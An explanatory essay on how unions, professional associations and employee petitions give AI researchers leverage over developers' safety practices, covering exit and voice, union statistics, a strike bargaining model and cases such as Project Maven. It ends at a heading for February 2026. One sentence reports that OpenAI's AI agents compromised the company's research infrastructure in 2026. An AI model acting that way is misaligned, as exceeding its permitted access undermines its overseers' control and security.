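# How unions, professional associations and employee groups influence AI developers' safety practices

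## The workers, their organisations and the limits they ask for

AI developers are companies that train AI models, and the few that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. AI developers employ researchers who design and train the models, engineers who turn them into products, and contractors who label data and check outputs. In 2018 Google staff petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Since then, many people who work for AI developers have tried to change what the companies build, how they test it and who they sell it to. Workers in film studios, ports and hospitals have made related demands of deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work.

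Much of what workers and their organisations want is safety constraints, which are limits that a developer accepts on training, testing, release or use in order to reduce harm. Examples include refusing to sell to a weapons programme and not releasing a model before outsiders have tested it. Developers sometimes adopt such limits voluntarily. When they would rather not, workers need leverage, meaning the ability to make refusing worse for the developer than agreeing. How much leverage workers have depends a good deal on how they organise.

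### Unions, professional associations and employee groups

A trade union is an organisation that workers join, usually for a fee, so that it can deal with their employer for them. Its particular power comes from union recognition, which means that the employer accepts, by choice or because the law requires it, that the union bargains for a defined group of workers (the bargaining unit). *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) explains that US unions typically win recognition one company at a time, through elections overseen by a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board. A recognised union can negotiate a contract, pursue breaches of it and call a strike if talks fail.

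*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a worker at Meta's London office who changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began recruiting for United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of Britain's Communication Workers Union. The worker believed that 500 sign-ups would be enough for the union to gain recognition. The Alphabet Workers Union, which staff at Google and its parent company formed in 2021, operates without recognition. Sum and colleagues call it a minority union, meaning that members join voluntarily and pay dues but are not a majority of the workplace, and the union cannot negotiate a collective agreement.

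A professional association admits people by occupation, regardless of employer. It sets standards or a code of conduct, and it can sanction its members but not their employers. Those sanctions matter more if the association controls entry to the work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, does not. The 2018 revision of its code of ethics includes a duty of "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine-learning systems. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but an expelled researcher could still train models. Computing workers have also used the ACM's conferences to protest. Sum and colleagues recount that a group named Computer People for Peace demonstrated there against the Vietnam War in the 1960s and 1970s.

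An employee group is staff who organise around a letter, a network or a campaign without union recognition. Membership can be very loose. *Worker power in the tech industry*, by the Tech Workers Coalition, defines membership of that all-volunteer network as attending meetings. The Meta employees who opposed the company's Model Capability Initiative in May 2026 are an example in AI. Meta's programme collects data on how staff use their computers, including mouse movements and keystrokes, and trains AI models on it. Employees posted flyers in at least five US offices, and more than 1,600 signed a petition.

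US law forbids employers to punish such groups for protected concerted activity, which is joint action by employees over working conditions. But it does not require employers to negotiate with them, so the groups rely mostly on bad publicity, friction inside the company and the hint that people may leave. This pressure can achieve little. Bansal reports that in April 2026, over 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a letter asking for higher severance pay and longer healthcare coverage. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. They sent these, and nothing happened. Recognition is meant to prevent that kind of reply by committing the employer to deal with the group.

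### Exit, voice and bargaining

The usual terms for how dissatisfied people can respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer whose usual brand has got worse, or a member of a declining organisation, can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). When people leave, the organisation has to guess why. Complaints come with reasons but are easier to ignore. People who are loyal to an organisation put off leaving and may try to repair it first.

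Hirschman argued that exit can weaken voice, using the example of a publicly funded school that is getting worse. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the critics best able to point out what has gone wrong, and it has no financial reason to improve. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if the researchers most worried about safety were the first to resign. Hirschman later acknowledged that exit can also strengthen voice. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving the country led others who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

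Jan Leike used both exit and voice when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led a team that worked on controlling future, more capable systems, and as he left he wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. The signatories of the Meta petition used only voice, since they objected but stayed in their jobs.

Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and citizens. In *The Two Faces of Unionism*, the economists Freeman and Medoff (1979) applied his terms to the workplace, where exit means quitting and voice means discussing with the employer what ought to change. They argued that voice at work has to be collective to be effective, for two reasons. First, many working conditions are public goods. Better lighting or a fair grievance procedure benefits everybody, including colleagues who did nothing to obtain it, so each person is tempted to let someone else complain. Second,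 an employer can fire a lone protester. Both reasons seem to apply more strongly to safety constraints than to lighting. If a developer tests a model more carefully, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, while the employee who insisted on the tests takes a personal risk.

Freeman and Medoff also argued that unions change which workers a firm responds to. A firm without a union responds to its "marginal" workers, those who will leave if conditions do not suit them, and can partly ignore those who will stay anyway. Union leaders have to win elections, so a union's demands tend towards the average preference of its members. It is not clear that this favours safety constraints. A developer without a union may go to some lengths to please a few researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. A union gives many more people a say, but a demand for outside testing, for example, then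 has to compete with what those people want on pay and layoffs.

Lewin's *Unionism and Employment Conflict Resolution* criticises this approach, arguing that Freeman and Medoff emphasised voice and neglected power, which any account of conflict at work needs. The objection is persuasive, and it is a reason to treat collective bargaining as a third route rather than a stronger form of voice. Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union acting for a defined group of workers. A company can acknowledge a petition and change nothing, but in bargaining workers hold back something the employer wants, either their agreement to a contract or their work. The closest example at a frontier developer is Google DeepMind, whose UK workers voted in May 2026 to unionise to try to stop the company from providing AI for military use.

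### Four kinds of demand

Some demands would limit who may buy a developer's technology and what they may use it for. Examples include the demands over Project Maven and those of No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against Google's and Amazon's work for the Israeli government. Immigration enforcement is a more recent target. In KQED's *Growing Wave of Silicon Valley Workers Condemns ICE*, a scholar named Dubal argues that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, could not operate without technology from Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft. Most demands of this kind rest on the same reasoning, that an activity becomes harder if its supplier stops. The employee group ICEOut.Tech and the Alphabet Workers Union also wanted executives to use their political access in Washington. Limits on weapons and surveillance customers are safety constraints, but lobbying by a chief executive is not, because it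 puts no limit on the developer.

Other demands concern development and release, such as testing before a model goes on sale, access for outside evaluators, and pauses in training. The best-known call for a pause came from outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories wanted a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. These demands are directly about safety, but they differ in purpose from limits on customers. People who want a pause are typically worried about catastrophic accidents or misuse, while people who oppose a military contract are often worried about what the system will do when it works as the customer intends. A researcher can hold either view without the other, so supporters of a campaign that combines them may agree on less than its organisers assumed.

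Staff also ask for rights of their own, mainly the right to refuse and the freedom to speak. The right to refuse is a contractual right to decline a project on moral or safety grounds without penalty. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers, among other things, not to use non-disparagement clauses (contract terms that bar a worker from criticising the employer) against people who raise concerns about risk. Both rights make it easier to obtain safety constraints and to find out when a company has broken one. They are not safety constraints themselves, because a developer could grant both and go on training and selling models as before.

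On 16 July 2026, members of the Alphabet Workers Union delivered a petition to Google's headquarters asking for more protection against layoffs. According to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026), 4,500 employees had signed it. The union wants Google to offer voluntary exit packages before it forces anyone out, end quotas in performance ratings and protect workers on visas. None of these demands would restrict an AI model. But Dan Freedman, a union member who had been a software engineer at Google for 14 years, told Bansal that once the handling of jobs was settled "we can start making more powerful demands", so job security may be a first step towards other demands. He also complained that leadership had replaced careful, deliberate engineering with an instruction to "ship it now", which is a claim about how carefully Google checks what it releases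 as well as a grievance about working conditions.

The Meta petition is hard to classify because a ban on collecting employees' keystrokes would technically limit AI training, but the workers were fighting surveillance of themselves. Meta said in June that employees could pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. This eased working conditions but left the training programme in place, so it is better to count it as a labour concession than as a safety constraint.

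### Why software has few unions

In 2025, 3.7% of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations belonged to a union (about 239,000 of 6.5 million), compared with 10.0% of all wage and salary workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The table also gives rates for some fields whose unions and professions have dealt with AI; "covered" also includes non-members whose jobs fall under a union contract.

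| US workers, 2025 | Union members | Covered by a union |
|---|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Private sector | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Public sector | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Architecture and engineering occupations | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical occupations | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Motion picture and sound recording industries | 11.0% | 12.8% |
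| Transportation and warehousing industry | 13.6% | 14.9% |

The gap between 3.7% and 10.0% overstates how unusual software is, because public employees raise the national average. The difference from the private sector as a whole is about two percentage points. "Computer and mathematical" is also a broad category. Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment* gives 2024 union membership as 8.8% for network and systems administrators and 4.9% for web developers. The Bureau publishes no rate for AI developers. The rate in professional and technical services, an industry group that includes a lot of software and research work, was 1.3%.

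High pay is the most familiar explanation. Full-time workers in computing had median earnings of $2,015 a week in 2025, against $1,204 for all full-time workers. In most of the economy, union organisers can also point out that members earn more than non-members ($1,404 against $1,174). In computing, members earn less ($1,665 against $2,045), so organisers lose that selling point, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that such comparisons do not control for the many other differences between the two groups. The unionised computing jobs may simply be the lower-paid ones.

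Share awards also give employees a financial reason to dislike strikes and limits on sales that would reduce the company's revenue. Many technology companies pay part of a salary in shares, which employees receive over several years, so they gain when the company's value rises.

Job mobility also matters, because quitting is less trouble than organising for an engineer who can find an equally good job within weeks. Hirschman's framework predicts that easy exit reduces voice. The number of software workers in that position is open to dispute. Ronil Hira, a political scientist at Howard University, argued in KQED's *Tech Worker Organizing Is Nothing New But Actually Forming Unions Is* that most have little control over their employment, and that a majority work outside Silicon Valley, often in the back offices of banks, insurers and media organisations.

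Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 US workplaces and identified obstacles to organising other than workers' comfort. Companies subcontract work, which splits the workforce between employers, and the law requires unions to win recognition at each company separately. Workers on H-1B visas depend on their employer for their immigration status, so they take a greater risk when they speak up. The researchers also blame a culture that treats success as a personal achievement. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they mostly interviewed people who already thought of themselves as organisers. Their study is therefore better evidence about the obstacles organisers face than about why most of their colleagues never join.

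### Layoffs and AI by 2026

Some of these explanations have weakened. Bansal counts close to 400,000 layoffs of tech workers between the start of 2025 and June 2026, more than 150,000 in 2026, and several companies named AI as the reason. Meta cut about a tenth of its staff in May. The London organiser said that until recently most colleagues had thought high pay with some chance of a layoff was a "fair deal". Monitoring and forced transfers to AI teams changed their minds.

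Emily Mazo, a researcher at Columbia University who studies collective action in tech, divides recent organising by tech workers into waves. From about 2014 to 2019, workers organised mostly around outside issues such as immigration policy and government contracts. Employers ignored them or retaliated, and from 2019 to 2022 workers turned to their own conditions and to forming unions. The current wave includes both kinds of demand, but workers feel much less secure after rolling layoffs that began in late 2022 and companies' promises to automate programming. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) also names AI and immigration enforcement as new reasons to unionise. It profiles Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager who kept politics out of the office until 2023 and has since become a core organiser of the Tech Workers Coalition.

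There is little evidence so far that this has produced more union members. Freedman said that conversations about organising at Google had doubled in a year, and Kaitlin Cort, founder of the organising group What We Will, said that most people who now approach her are interested in a union. Both are organisers and have some reason to be optimistic. The largest US tech unions that Bansal lists are at the University of California, with around 2,100 workers, and the New York Times, with over 700, and neither employer is a frontier developer. The national rate has hardly moved since 2020, when membership in computer and mathematical occupations was around 3.8%, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The 2025 figure comes from a small sample with October missing, and it predates the campaigns of spring 2026, so it cannot show whether they are having an effect.

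Layoffs give people a reason to join a union, but they also make dismissal more frightening and workers easier to replace. Freedman said his colleagues used to have several other jobs they could go to, but no longer do. AI researchers with scarce skills may be an exception.

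## What makes a threat by AI researchers credible

A threat to stop work is credible when the employer believes that staff would carry it out and that the stoppage would harm the company. AI researchers have hardly ever gone on strike, so the evidence about their leverage is mostly indirect and comes from what developers pay them, what a delay costs, and how much of the work could continue without them.

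### Shared culture and scarce talent

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield first set out why AI researchers might win disputes with their employers. He reviewed activism between 2013 and 2019 and attributed its successes to a shared culture and a shortage of talent.

AI researchers shared a culture because their field was small. They went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and had strong norms of responsibility, so they could agree on a demand and spread it quickly. In April 2018, 50 researchers threatened to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified it would not work on such weapons.

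The shortage gave researchers bargaining power, which Belfield defines as the ability to impose losses on the other side if there is no agreement, while avoiding or absorbing your own. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" because there were not enough of them. Estimates of the worldwide talent pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, too widely to show how scarce researchers were. Pay is better evidence, since in 2018 specialists with little or no industry experience could make between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and shares.

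Belfield was unsure that this would last. He expected universities and online courses to train more researchers, and thought a larger community might be less united. He also pointed to the lack of unions and to non-disclosure agreements, which stop people from speaking publicly even after they leave.

Some of this caution now looks justified. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, builds on Belfield's argument and still thinks AI workers' skills and mobility give them power, but says their resistance seems to have lessened in recent years. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, so it evidently thought it could manage without them. Belfield expected new graduates to compete with researchers, but he did not discuss the biggest change, which is that AI models were doing part of researchers' work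 by 2026.

In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that researchers at the leading AI companies should use their leverage while they have it. For now they are irreplaceable in training more capable models, which is very valuable work. But the companies' main goal is to automate AI research, and once they achieve it they can buy computer chips instead of hiring researchers. Lovely doubts that researchers could stop their employers from pursuing automation itself, but thinks they have a lot of influence over whether a company signs a contract with the Pentagon.

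### A simple bargaining model

A small model makes it easier to see what these arguments depend on. A developer that faces a threatened stoppage gains by conceding when

q × w × T × (1 − r) > K

Here q is the chance that the stoppage happens if the developer refuses, w is the loss per week if all work stops, and T is the length of the stoppage in weeks. r is the share of the work that continues without the strikers, and K is the cost of the safety constraint they want. The left side is the developer's expected loss if it refuses.

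As an invented example, suppose w is $100m, T is four weeks, q is 0.5 and K is $100m. If 30% of the work continues (r = 0.3), the expected loss is 0.5 × $100m × 4 × 0.7 = $140m, which is more than the cost of conceding (K), so the developer should concede. If 80% continues, the expected loss is only $40m, and the developer should refuse. The expected loss equals K at r = 0.5. The table also shows a 12-week stoppage, with the other figures unchanged.

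| Share of work that continues (r) | Expected loss, 4 weeks | Expected loss, 12 weeks | Cost of conceding (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $140m | $420m | $100m |
| 0.5 | $100m | $300m | $100m |
| 0.8 | $40m | $120m | $100m |

At r = 0.8, even a strike that was certain to happen would cost the developer only $80m over four weeks, so greater determination would not be enough without a longer strike. In practice, q would probably fall as T rose, because fewer people would join a strike they expected to last three months.

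The model also shows why some demands are much harder to win than others. Dropping one military customer costs a developer that customer's revenue, while a pause in training delays everything that depends on the next AI model. Suppose staff want a pause of P weeks, and each paused week costs the developer as much as a week of complete stoppage. Then K equals w × P, so w cancels out and the developer gains by conceding only if q × T × (1 − r) is greater than P. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.3, staff would have to threaten a stoppage of more than 11 weeks to win a four-week pause. K would be lower if rivals also paused, because the developer would not fall behind.

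This calculation deliberately leaves out bad publicity and the researchers who might quit after a refusal, both of which make refusing more harmful to the developer. It also leaves out precedent, which may make conceding more harmful, since a developer that gives way once can expect more demands.

### Pay, hiring and staying power

High pay suggests that r is low, because a company would not pay so much for people it could easily replace. It also lets staff save enough to go without a salary for a while, which raises T. But well-paid people lose more if the company dismisses them, which lowers q.

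Lovely says that leading researchers can command "billion-dollar compensation packages". At most a handful of people can do this, and their pay is little guide to the bargaining position of an ordinary research engineer. Ariella Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives some evidence about a whole workplace, Google DeepMind's London office. Her sources there told her that researchers are hard to replace, that human resources staff worry a lot about people leaving, and that the company has had no layoffs in years. New recruits are also hard to train when the technology may change before they have finished learning it. Her sources support the union, so they have a reason to emphasise their own importance, but a long period without layoffs fits their account.

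Junior researchers are probably in a weaker position. In The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, says he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. The article adds that internships at OpenAI are likely to be scarce. Scarce internships could, however, strengthen experienced researchers' position for some years, because a company that trains fewer beginners will later have fewer people to replace its senior staff.

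Staff with another job waiting risk little by threatening to quit. This is partly why OpenAI's board had to take it seriously when most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023. A strike is different because the strikers want to keep their jobs. Belfield cites a small survey of UK tech workers in which 16% of those working on AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. That indicates that AI workers are unusually willing to quit, but not that they would stay and strike together.

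### The cost of a delay

No developer publishes an estimate of w, but it is probably higher than it used to be because AI development has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a developer set back four weeks would lose about as much progress as it used to make in seven or eight weeks. If its rivals kept working, it would fall further behind than it would have in 2024.

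Timing also matters, because a strike just before a very large public share sale would presumably alarm investors much more than the same strike a year later. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in early November that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever.

OpenAI's interruptions to its own work in summer 2026 provide some evidence on the other side. After its AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good outputs, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Then, on 7 August, it put extra security restrictions on Astra, its new flagship model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that in the following week, the computing power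 allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

A stoppage by one team could therefore harm a developer less than the team expects, because colleagues would find other uses for its chips. But OpenAI's researchers were at work and could redirect the computing power themselves, which they would not do if the whole research staff went on strike. The figures also measure only how busy the chips were, and work on an older model may be worth much less to the company than work on its next one.

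### Automation and the work that continues

Lovely's argument depends most on r, and the developers have published a good deal about automation in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

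Anthropic later tried to measure AI's role in research and engineering work as a whole. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's scale, which runs from 0, where AI is not involved, to 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the measured work reached level 5.

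OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. By mid-August, its research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

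None of these numbers measures r directly. If a model writes 80% of the code but an engineer has to tell it what to write and check the result, most of that code stops being written when the engineer goes on strike. Automation of this kind can even increase an individual engineer's leverage, because an engineer who can produce much more than one could in 2024 also has much more to withhold. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, and the engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

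However, colleagues who keep working can also do more to cover for the strikers. How much more depends on what limits the pace of research. If the limit is people's time to direct and check the agents, the remaining staff are already busy and cannot take on much extra. If the limit is computing power, they can use the strikers' share of the chips for their own experiments, and r could be well above the share of staff still at work. OpenAI says that computing power already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, which would make a strike less disruptive.

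The measurements are not very reliable. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that AI systems are judging work done by AI. Staff surveys are not much better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in an Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such effects. By autumn, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to judge how replaceable staff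 are by how productive they say AI makes them.

Outside assessment has helped only partly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR still concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration, largely by assisting human researchers, and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

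This fits Lovely's claim fairly well. Researchers who decide what to try and which results to trust still seem hard to replace, while AI increases what each of them produces, roughly as one would expect at a peak in their power. Nobody knows how long this will last. Lovely expected full automation of AI research to come after 2026. After METR's report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full automation less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could slow progress.

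Researchers could also lose their leverage before they become replaceable, because negotiations depend on what managers believe r to be. The DeepMind employees whom Steinhorn interviewed want to unionise before companies start to claim that automation can replace them. A developer that expects r to rise from 0.3 to 0.8 within a year also has a reason to prolong negotiations without agreeing to anything.

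### Shares and reluctant colleagues

Many researchers own shares in the company they would strike against, so they would bear part of the loss they caused. Google used this kind of financial stake in 2017, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from it. Lovely recounts that Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

The risk of dismissal probably deters researchers from striking more than the fall in the share price does. A researcher with $5m of shares in a developer worth $500bn (again, these are invented figures) would lose about $1,400 if a strike reduced the company's value by $140m. A constraint that permanently reduced the company's value by 5% would cost the same person $250,000, so shares are a stronger reason to oppose an expensive constraint than to avoid a short strike. Employees who are dismissed usually lose the shares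 they have not yet received, which may be worth millions.

Researchers are safer from dismissal when many of them act together. Google could dismiss 50 protesters without much disruption, but a developer that dismissed most of its researchers would disrupt its own work for much longer than a strike could. Owning shares may also hold researchers back less once they can sell them. Someone who has already sold their shares and saved the money can afford to take a risk, while someone waiting for their company to go public has a strong reason to avoid trouble until then.

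Recruiting many strikers is difficult, however, because colleagues may disagree with the demand, or may let others take the risk and still benefit if the strike succeeds. Disagreement may be the more serious obstacle at AI developers. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's existential risk than about contracts with war departments. If that is right, staff in a San Francisco office could be divided over a demand that has united support in the London office.

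A strike can work without everyone taking part, though. If a small group runs a training process that few others understand, their absence could stop far more than their share of the work. Belfield argued in 2020 that AI companies cannot keep running with a skeleton crew. That was reasonable then, but it is less certain now that a few people can direct many AI agents.

### Rivals that take the work

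A developer that accepts a constraint may lose the work to another company. When Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took it over. Anthropic has similarly argued that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's summary in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

This objection is mainly about whether a concession would do any good, not whether workers could win it, but it also affects the bargaining. Managers can expect a higher K if a rival gains the revenue and the customer relationship, and staff are less likely to risk their jobs for something they think is futile. The rival may also be harder to influence. Belfield argued that Palantir is less sensitive to public opinion than Google because it relies on large clients rather than the general public.

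Lovely replies that workers at rival companies also have leverage and may not want their work used in this way either, and that one success sets an example for others. The KAIST boycott partly supports him, since the researchers who took part did not need to share an employer. The shortage of talent that protects staff at one frontier developer also applies at the others. But his argument requires staff at several companies to want the same thing at about the same time, and it is weakest where the rival has recruited people who are happy to do the work. A rival is also rarely a perfect substitute. If the next supplier has a worse model or needs a year to catch up, the first company's refusal delays the activity without preventing it.

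### Models that are already in use

Customers can keep using and paying for a model while its researchers are on strike, so the developer may lose very little revenue in the first weeks. But Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who took part in the union campaign before she resigned, told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their developers "cannot afford strikes".

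She is right about maintenance, but AI now does some of it. Besides the 800 fixes, Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else, and within about two hours Claude had found the cause and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. An engineer still had to start the process, but a few managers could perhaps do that during a strike, at least for a while.

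The stronger reply is that AI models go out of date quickly. A developer that stops improving its products will lose customers to rivals that keep improving theirs, so its losses start small and grow as the strike continues. The strike model above assumes the same loss every week, so it overstates the effect of a short strike and understates the effect of a long one. Researchers may therefore need to be able to strike for longer than the four weeks in the example.

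Threats to withhold work are weaker once a model has been trained, which is a particular problem for campaigns against military use. Belfield described employees as a third party whose agreement the government and company managers needed before they could expand military AI, because employees had to build it. That gave staff something like a veto over new systems. But when a defence ministry can use a general model that the company has already trained, it may need little further work from the researchers who object, and a strike would not interrupt its use of the model. Staff can still withhold the improvements that the ministry wants next.

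## Petitions and open letters

People who sign a petition or an open letter keep working, so the developer loses nothing immediately. Any pressure comes from what managers, colleagues and outsiders learn from the petition or letter.

A petition or open letter gives managers a minimum count of the staff who object to a project. Managers usually have no other good way to find this out, since most employees who dislike a project keep quiet about it. If people sign with their names, managers can also see which teams the сigners work in and how senior they are. In the bargaining model above, this information can raise managers' estimate of q, the chance that a refusal leads to a stoppage.

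Petitions and open letters show staff that colleagues share their concerns. An engineer who would object alongside 500 colleagues, but not by herself, needs to know that the other 500 are willing. Reis cites the sociologists Marwell and Oliver, who argued that collective action needs a critical mass of people or money. A public count of signatures shows how close a campaign is to that point. When The Decoder reported on an open letter by Google and OpenAI staff in February 2026, it had about 225 signatories. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450, and by 10 March Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900. One would expect this growth if people were waiting for others to sign first, although press coverage must also have reached staff who had not heard of the letter.

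Through an open letter, customers, journalists and potential recruits also learn about the dispute, so refusing the employees' demands does more harm to the developer's reputation. These outsiders have some reason to believe the employees. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan describe three grounds on which workers claim a say over AI: the system is used on them, they built it, or they know first-hand how it behaves. The third is probably the most persuasive to outsiders, who cannot inspect the systems themselves.

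### Why managers discount signatures

Signing a petition takes a minute and commits nobody to anything further, so managers cannot easily tell determined opponents from people with mild doubts. Over 4,000 Google employees signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven and at least 12 resigned, about one for every 330 signatures. At that rate, a letter with 600 signatures would lead to about two resignations. More employees might have resigned if Google had not given in, but a manager who knew these figures would not be very worried by a large number of signatures.

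Managers learn more from a signature when signing is risky. If an employer has dismissed protesters before, people who sign in their own names probably care a great deal. But fewer people will then sign, and some who do will ask for anonymity, which removes the risk and makes their signatures less informative.

Signatories can also commit to taking action. The researchers who wrote to KAIST in 2018 threatened a boycott, and the OpenAI staff who wrote to their board in November 2023 threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most letters contain no such commitment, and their results vary widely.

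| Letter | Signatories | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, April 2018 | Over 4,000 | Leave Maven and "the business of war" | Google let the contract lapse; another company took over the work |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | About 200 at first, later nearly 1,000 | Refuse mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing | Both companies signed Pentagon contracts; OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own |
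| Google, classified work, April 2026 | About 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse all classified military work | Google signed a contract the same day |
| Meta, May 2026 | Over 1,600 | Stop collecting staff computer use to train AI | Meta allowed short pauses, then halted collection after a data leak |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 at launch | US government help in building tools to slow AI development | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it; it did not ask them to slow down |

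### Project Maven

Google started work on Maven as a subcontractor in September 2017, and most staff heard about it only when journalists reported the contract in March 2018. In April, about 4,000 of them told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*).

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the Maven contract was "only" for $9 million. But The Intercept (2018) obtained emails in which Google's business developers expected the revenue to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year. On 1 June Greene gave way, telling cloud staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" after March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

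The signatories received a celebratory email that afternoon, which also included a warning about the AI principles Google was then writing: "we must ensure that we are not cut out of the process" (Bloomberg, *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts*, 2018). The principles included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but the company removed the pledge in 2025.

The letter changed Google's actions much more than the Pentagon's. Kent Walker, a Google senior vice-president, wrote in an email that another company would take over Maven and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service (The Intercept, March 2019). Palantir later took on the work, and Lovely notes that Maven became the system through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in classified settings.

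Some staff had gone further than the 4,000 signatories by withholding work Google wanted. Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. A senior executive postponed the feature, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). In the version of the story that Gulf Times carried, current and former employees called the boycott a catalyst for the wider protests.

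### Dismissals after the Nimbus protests

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Workers at both companies published an anonymous letter against it, but the companies kept the contract. On 16 April 2024, members of No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California.

Some accounts say Google fired 28 people, and others say about 50. The smaller number covers only the first dismissals, on 17 April. Google fired more than 20 others the following week after a further investigation, and the campaign put the total at about 50, the figure Lovely uses. The campaign said that some of these people had been bystanders, while Google maintained that all of them had taken part in disruption.

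Google did not fire anyone here for signing a letter, and occupying an office is much more confrontational. Even so, an employee deciding whether to sign cannot be sure which forms of protest the company will tolerate. Sum and colleagues say that US tech companies increasingly respond to organising with firings and mass layoffs.

### The February 2026 letter

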